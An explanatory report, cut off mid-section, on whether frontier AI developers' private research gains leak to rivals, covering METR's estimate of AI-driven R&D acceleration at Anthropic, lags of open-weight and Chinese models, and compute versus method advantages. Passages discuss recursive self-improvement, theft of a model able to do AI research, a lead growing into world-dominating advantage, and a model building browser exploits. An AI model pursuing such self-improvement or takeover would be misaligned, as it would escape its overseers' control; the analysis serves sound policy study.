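# Do AI Developers' Private Research Gains Leak to Their Competitors?

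## What would it mean for a private research gain to leak?

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the United States and, some months behind, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. These companies sell their models, and the leading ones also use them in-house to write code, run experiments and prepare material for training the next model, a practice called internal deployment. It often starts before customers get access, and some models stay internal for a long time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025).

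A private research gain is an improvement, not shared with outsiders, in how fast or how well a developer builds models. It might be a cheaper way to train, a better data filter, or an in-house coding tool that saves every researcher an afternoon a week. A company that kept all such gains to itself could get steadily further ahead of its competitors, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. If rivals pick up the gains within a few months, the company gets little more than a brief head start.

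### How one gain helps produce the next

Suppose a developer has a model good enough to write the code for experiments. Its researchers run more experiments each week, and one experiment reveals a better training method. The developer uses that method to train its next model and gets a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The researchers give this model longer and harder tasks, which speeds up the search for the next method.

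Frontier developers already use their own best models to build better ones, often before release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One attendee had used his company's internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a cruder measure. As of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. This doesn't measure the speed of research, because code is only one part of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks Claude could soon build its own successor with no human involved, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*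 (2026).

None of this guarantees that the gains compound. Toner and colleagues describe several possible outcomes. In one, AI at first adds perhaps 20% to researchers' productivity, then multiplies it by 10, by 100 and by 1,000 as it takes over more of the work. This acceleration is usually called a software intelligence explosion when better software alone drives it, with no need for more chips. In another, automation keeps rising, but each round of effort yields too little further progress, and capability levels off early. In a third, AI takes over the coding and the experiments, but people still have to devise research programs and operate data centers, and those slower steps limit the overall pace. The workshop's participants disagreed about which outcome to expect, and its organizers doubted that new data would resolve the disagreement in advance.

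### What a developer holds

Much of what a developer holds is information, which a rival can copy without removing the original. The most concrete piece is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone may download.

Algorithmic insights are harder to locate. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method, data recipe or setting that gets more capability from the same computing power. Such insights have mattered a great deal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed score fell by half about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It also points out that one insight may sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's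 heads at the same time. Valuable insights can also be small. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A developer also has training data and practice environments. An environment is a simulated task with a way to score the result, such as a broken program to repair and an automatic test of the repair. The developer's staff also have tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down and which others learn mainly through practice and personal contact. For example, they may know which warning signs in a training run matter or which published tricks fail at large scale. Finally, the developer has the finished model, whose behavior every paying customer can see. A rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

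Unlike research insights, chips, electricity and money cannot be copied. A rival that wants more chips has to buy or rent them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, calculated that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, therefore limits what a leaked insight is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. But a developer short of chips most needs a recipe that reduces the computing required. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

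### Leaks, and things that look like leaks

Diffusion is the spread of a method or capability to other developers by any route. A leak is a kind of diffusion in which a private gain reaches a rival without the developer intending it. A leak can be legal, as when an engineer joins a rival and remembers what worked at the old job, or illegal, as when a thief copies files.

Deliberate release covers the papers, open-weight models and products that a developer chooses to put out. A single release can be partly deliberate and partly a leak, because a company that sells access to a model intends customers to use it but does not intend competitors to distill it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to respond by keeping their largest models in-house and selling smaller ones distilled from them.

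Independent rediscovery happens when a rival finds the same thing through its own work. This narrows the lead even though nothing has leaked, and security could not have prevented it. How soon it happens varies a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

Two developers may also buy the same product from the same outside firm, such as a set of practice environments. If the firm designed the product itself and sells it to anyone, neither developer has lost a secret. It is a leak, however, when the firm passes on to one developer what the other asked it to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vendors with access to information among the routes an attacker could use.

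When a competitor ships a similar feature three months later, outsiders may struggle to tell from the feature alone whether someone talked, someone read a paper, or someone had the same idea. The likely routes also depend on which developers are competing. Among American developers, researchers change employers so often that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) compares the frontier to a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Discussion of leaks from the United States to China focuses more on espionage, distillation and published work, though Aschenbrenner also worried that a Chinese developer might hire someone who knew the secrets.

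### Copying a result and copying the process behind it

A rival that steals a weights file can run the model the same day. It has the result of the leader's research and may learn a little about the methods by studying the file. To produce the next model, it would still need the training code, the practice environments, the record of what failed, people who can interpret a strange result, and the chips.

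A stolen insight is nearly the reverse case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

Even an insight is only one product of the research process. A developer that gets this year's method through a leak but can't find next year's on its own will need another leak next year. A leak of the whole research process, including the tools and the people who run it, would therefore matter much more than a leak of any single method, and is probably much rarer.

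The distinction gets weaker as models do more of the research. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of weights for a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. The thief could then use the model to develop better ones, even from far behind. It would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model and test their ideas.

### One improvement through every channel

Suppose a developer's staff, with help from an unreleased model, discover that they can reach a given score with half the computing by training a model mostly on tasks it currently solves about half the time. The idea fits in one sentence, but making it work took scheduling code, a dozen carefully chosen settings, a library of tasks sorted by difficulty, and several failed versions.

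| Channel | What arrives at the rival | What does not arrive | Kind of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | The idea and whatever settings the developer chose to print | The task library, most of the failures | Deliberate release |
| Open-weight model | A model that benefited from the method | Most of the method | Deliberate release |
| Conversation at a party | The idea, and the news that it works | Code, settings, tasks | Leak |
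| Engineer who changes employer | The idea, remembered settings, a sense of what failed | Code and tasks, if the engineer obeys the law | Leak |
| Theft of code and documents | Code, settings, written notes | Unwritten know-how | Leak |
| Theft of weights | The finished model, ready to run | Most of the method | Leak |
| Distillation of the released model | A partial imitation of its abilities | The method | Leak |
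| Close observation of the product | A hint that training has become cheaper | Nearly everything | Leak, a faint one |
| Contractor who built the tasks | Some tasks, perhaps a clue to how the developer sorts them | Code and settings | Leak |
| Shared supplier's catalog | Similar practice tasks | The idea of how to schedule them | Purchase |
| Independent rediscovery | The idea, in a version the rival's own staff understand | Nothing essential | Rediscovery |

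Even the party conversation could save a rival months. A research team normally has to choose among many ideas without knowing which will work, and hearing that a competitor has made one work removes much of that doubt. Distillation gives the rival a better model right away but doesn't make its own training any cheaper. None of these leaks gives the rival more chips. A leaked method that halved the leader's costs would also halve the costs of a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, but that rival would still run far fewer experiments.

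### Three months behind

There are two ways to measure a lead. A clock-time lead is how long a follower will need to reach the leader's current position. A capability lead is how much better the leader's model or methods are than the follower's at the same moment. The two are easy to confuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, confused them in an argument about how a company might come to dominate the world, and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

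A follower that stays three months behind the leader falls further behind in capability when progress speeds up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one capability score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. A three-month lag is therefore a gap of 1.5 points at the slower rate and 3.5 points at the faster one.

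In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and by an average of 8 points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two averages evidently don't convert at that rate, so anyone citing "the gap" needs to specify whether they mean the gap in months or in points.

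### Two positions

On one view, private gains stay inside the company and compound. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and that a few American ones would soon have a lead worth 10 or 100 times as much computing unless their secrets got out. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected them to deploy such models publicly. In the most extreme version of this view, the lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chose to.

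The other position is that gains spread and leads stay short. Participants in the same interviews listed the pressures: companies want to make money from their models, insiders leak milestones, and the field has a culture of boasting about capabilities. A fast follower can build on discoveries that others paid for. The four-month lag of open-weight models fits this view, although it covers only publicly visible models.

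Mertens and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. If they are right, a leading developer could keep most of its lead even if most of its secrets leaked, and a competitor with more chips could overtake it even if none did.

Aschenbrenner agreed partly with both sides. He thought the secrets would be worth an enormous amount to a company that kept them, but also that anyone could pick them up at a San Francisco party. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the leak rate, which is the share of a leader's private ideas that reaches rivals per unit of time, and about how much a rival can do with an idea without the people and machines behind it.

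## How much is AI speeding up research inside a leading developer?

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the private research gains that a rival might hope to obtain.

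METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to its study of Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff members and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version of the study.

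METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to tasks with clear right answers, and METR was unsure how far it carries over to messier work.

### Where the estimate comes from

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further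 progress harder to measure.

The scores of Anthropic's recent internal models raise the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that the company had published with an earlier model to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

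METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, that means AI help alone would have Anthropic moving at about 1.8 times its old pace. METR called the judgment substantially uncertain, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it.

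METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI helps with tasks such as optimizing code. In one test, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

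The evidence on how well models choose what to try next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

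### Why adding other developers lowers the figure

The estimate of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

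The estimate divides the new pace by the old one, so underestimating the old pace makes the acceleration look too large. On the first reading, some of the apparent doubling is therefore an artifact of a poor starting point. On the second, the other developers' scores are the less trustworthy ones, and 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic. METR did not determine which reading is correct.

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away, because each figure compares a company's pace only with its own past pace. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 8 points a year on some index and now gains 16, while a rival used to gain 12 and now gains 17. Anthropic has doubled its pace and the rival has sped up by only about 1.4 times, but the rival is still improving faster. To see who is gaining on whom, one needs to know each company's current speed and position.

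The figure of 1.4 is also consistent with the whole field having sped up, which could have causes other than AI doing research. Reasoning models, which many developers adopted, seem to have sped up the field once before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested. METR's baseline period already includes about a year of those models, so their arrival can't explain all of the later rise.

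### Anthropic's estimate of itself

Anthropic has its own reason to track this speedup, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and when automated research, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

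In April 2026 Anthropic judged that it was "well short" of such a doubling. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic nonetheless added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

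In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

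The disagreement over the size of the speed-up is therefore small. In August, Anthropic and METR disagreed over whether a number very close to two was above or below two, and the measurement uncertainty is many times larger than that difference.

### Asking the staff

A simpler method is to ask researchers how much faster they work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Cotra, staff have more recently given informal estimates of about 12 times.

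There is good reason to distrust such answers, because people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The same slowdown is unlikely today, since models have improved enormously and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them.

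METR made a similar complaint in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that Anthropic make clear what its survey measures or leave it out, and suggests that a third party run the survey.

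Experiments would be better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to update its study, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained least from it, which would bias the estimate downward. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task took.

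### From lines of code to research speed

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate by how much.

He started from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function. It treats research output as a product of two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues:

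research output = code^β × everything else^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa took to be one half. If the amount of code goes up eightfold and everything else stays the same, output goes up by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code can substitute moderately well for other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general version, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. A low σ means that extra code helps little without more of the other work.

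| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code were of little use, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would need to have made each hour of coding vastly more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. They would then spend the hours they saved on other work. If extra code were very useful, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would be enough to explain the eightfold rise.

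The eightfold figure is the weak point, because AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's early experiment, developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had it. Kwa's estimate falls to around two after a mid-range correction for this and an allowance for AI helping less with the most important code. Researchers may also be producing code of little value, or writing more code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5, though he said that others at METR disagreed. AI that also helped with the thinking would raise the estimate.

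Research also needs computing power to run experiments, so making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Kwa borrowed a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on researcher speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With the same amount of computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times faster speed up research by only about 1.8 times, so an eightfold increase in code might less than double the pace of research.

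Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic, reasoned in the other direction, from a doubling in the pace of overall progress to the speedup in researchers' labor it would require. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times faster for overall progress to double. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra guesses that the labor speedup needed at present is about ten times, though she considers substantially more or less plausible.

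Kwa had estimated that doubling the pace of research would require speeding up researchers by only about 3.5 times. The two estimates differ mainly because Cotra asks what would double the growth of capability, which comes partly from training compute that researchers don't control. Kwa was also writing in July about code from the spring, so his figure of 1.8 and METR's figure of two for October may both be right, though neither calculation is precise enough to confirm the other.

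### One company's number

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR called its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented", which implies that it has had nothing comparable at OpenAI or Google. A doubling at Anthropic gives it a growing lead only if its rivals have sped up less. They have their own strong models and coding agents, and may have sped up just as much without learning anything from Anthropic. Without the same measurements at each company, outsiders can't compare the speedups, let alone work out how much of a rival's progress came from leaks.

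## How far behind the leaders are other developers?

Outsiders can test the models that the leading companies release to see who is behind and by how much, but they can't yet compare how fast research is moving inside those companies.

### The American leaders

Two models led the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it set a record of 174 points. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

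A five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week. OpenAI can't have built its model in that week, so it must have done most of the work before Fable 5.2 came out.

Which company leads also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's older Fable 5.1 had 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering.

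Google is close behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Fable 5.1 and about three points below GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Argon is eight points below Fable 5.2, but Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues consider an impressive but overrated improvement.

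The available index scores for Meta and xAI are older. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, a level Anthropic had reached two months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, about the same as a model OpenAI had released that April. Both companies have newer models, so these scores show only where they used to stand. The scores also can't be compared directly with the November ones, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as test results come in. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, although the model hadn't changed.

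The gaps among the American leaders are often small enough for one release to reverse them, so a company can look behind simply because a rival released a model more recently. In the current period of AI agents, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

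### Open-weight and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. Some Chinese models are closed, but in April 2026 this made little difference to the comparison. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 151.6 scored by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6.

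Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own measurements of the gap. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have also measured it.

| Measured by | Date | Followers | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General | 3 months, or 7 points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
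| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a growing lag, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for one model, on tests that CAISI chose.

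AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short, narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched one released seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for previous open-weight models, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

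A model half a year behind the leaders can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

For Moonshot's more recent models, the answer depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' set of benchmarks. CAISI and AISI tested the same model's hacking ability in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

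The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a different combined scale run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before, although Moonshot didn't post the weights until November 4. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the same model 46 to 47 points, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models. The October score came from version 4.3.2 of the index, and a later version with harder tests would explain the drop.

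### How to calculate a lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The number of days since then is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

Take April 23, 2026, when the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. These are some of the closed models that had led the index up to that day:

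| Leading closed model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 159.4 |

The gap is about 8 points (159.4 versus 151.6). A day earlier, before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it was 6.

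The simplest way to measure the gap in months is to find when the closed frontier passed Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. That happened on November 18, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from November 17, the last day the frontier was no better than Kimi K2.6, the lag is 157 days, or about five months.

But the scores are uncertain, and a difference of two or three points may be noise. Epoch AI therefore draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each one. It counts an open-weight model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 passes this easier test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which led until February 4, the lag shrinks to 78 days, about two and a half months.

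Epoch AI's headline figure of four months is based on the easier rule. The stricter rule gives an average of six months, which is much closer to the nearly seven months that a gap of 8 points implies.

Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long the first leading closed model of each era stayed unmatched. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

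Three eras are thin evidence for that conclusion, and six months is more than half of 8.5. The method also doesn't account for what the closed developers do in the meantime. On the day Moonshot released it, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index too, but 6 points behind the best closed model.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose organizers keep most or all of the questions secret. It found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

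The comparison measures the time between a closed model first passing some score on a benchmark, such as 60%, and an open-weight model first passing the same score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Where those were the first closed and open models to pass a given score, the lag was 4.3 months. The analysis used about 110 such pairs.

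Public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for them. Test questions may slip into the training data. Developers can also build practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks, which raises scores more than general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do more of it, and says its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, regardless of their benchmark scores, though they attribute some of that preference to Anthropic's better tools.

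The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could help a closed model reach a given score early and make the lag look longer. For work that nobody has turned into a public test, the lag is probably closer to eight to ten months than to four, but neither figure comes from measuring such work directly.

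The same comparison found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues find that it closes faster each time. These findings can both be right, because Cloutier and colleagues choose new benchmarks for each era and measure only how long followers take to match that era's first leading models. The comparison of 17 benchmarks is the better guide to how far behind followers are at a given moment.

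### Reading the gaps

All of these figures compare models that people outside the company can test. If a developer keeps its best model to itself, they don't show its true lead. Even a released model may be months old when it comes out. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos, they estimate a delay of only 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable, even if training ended as early as mid-February.

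Such delays can matter as much as the lag itself. Suppose a leader releases a model 114 days after finishing its training, and a follower releases an equally good model four months later, one month after finishing training. The follower looks four months behind, but it finished training almost seven months after the leader did.

When progress speeds up, a steady lag in months can also mean a growing gap in capability. The gap in points hardly changed between Epoch AI's October and May estimates, so there was no clear sign of this by the spring. Fable 5.2 then scored above the trend since 2024, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is only one model.

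A short lag doesn't show that anything leaked. Followers could catch up just as quickly by finding the same methods themselves or by buying more chips. Cloutier and colleagues believe that rivals work out what a leader has done, copy it and close the gap, with help from distillation. They may well be right, but their data measure only how long catching up took.

Developers can reach nearly equal scores with very different amounts of training compute. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 six months later. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot must have made up for the difference somehow, but we can't tell from the scores whether it relied on its own research, published papers or another company's model.

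## Is a leader's advantage secret knowledge or computing power?

A leak can remove a leader's advantage only to the extent that the advantage comes from methods rather than chips. Comparing two models, such as Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, can't show which matters more, because either one may be unusually efficient or wasteful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for a pattern across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

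### Separating compute from methods

The study uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. It calculates training compute with a standard rule: six times the number of learned numbers in the model, times the number of word fragments in its training data. It then fits this equation to all the models at once:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + company + remainder

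The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They account for the 100% ceiling on scores, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

| Term | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much better a model gets with more compute, for the same company and period | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
| Release period | Improvement over time that developers share | The latest of three periods is worth 7.5 times the compute of the earliest |
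| Company | A developer's average efficiency, compared with small developers | From 2.3 times (DeepSeek) to about 61 times (Microsoft and Nvidia) |
| Remainder | Everything particular to one model, such as its specialization | A 41-fold spread in efficiency between a company's better and worse models |

An effect can be expressed as the increase in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. The latest period adds 0.69 to the log-odds, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the latest period's effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

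Company effects explain 14–18% of the differences in score, which is the evidence for a "secret sauce". Training compute explains about 32%, and nearly half remains unexplained. One company can train two models that differ 41-fold in efficiency, so even a developer with excellent methods evidently doesn't apply them equally well every time.

### What the 80–90% figure means

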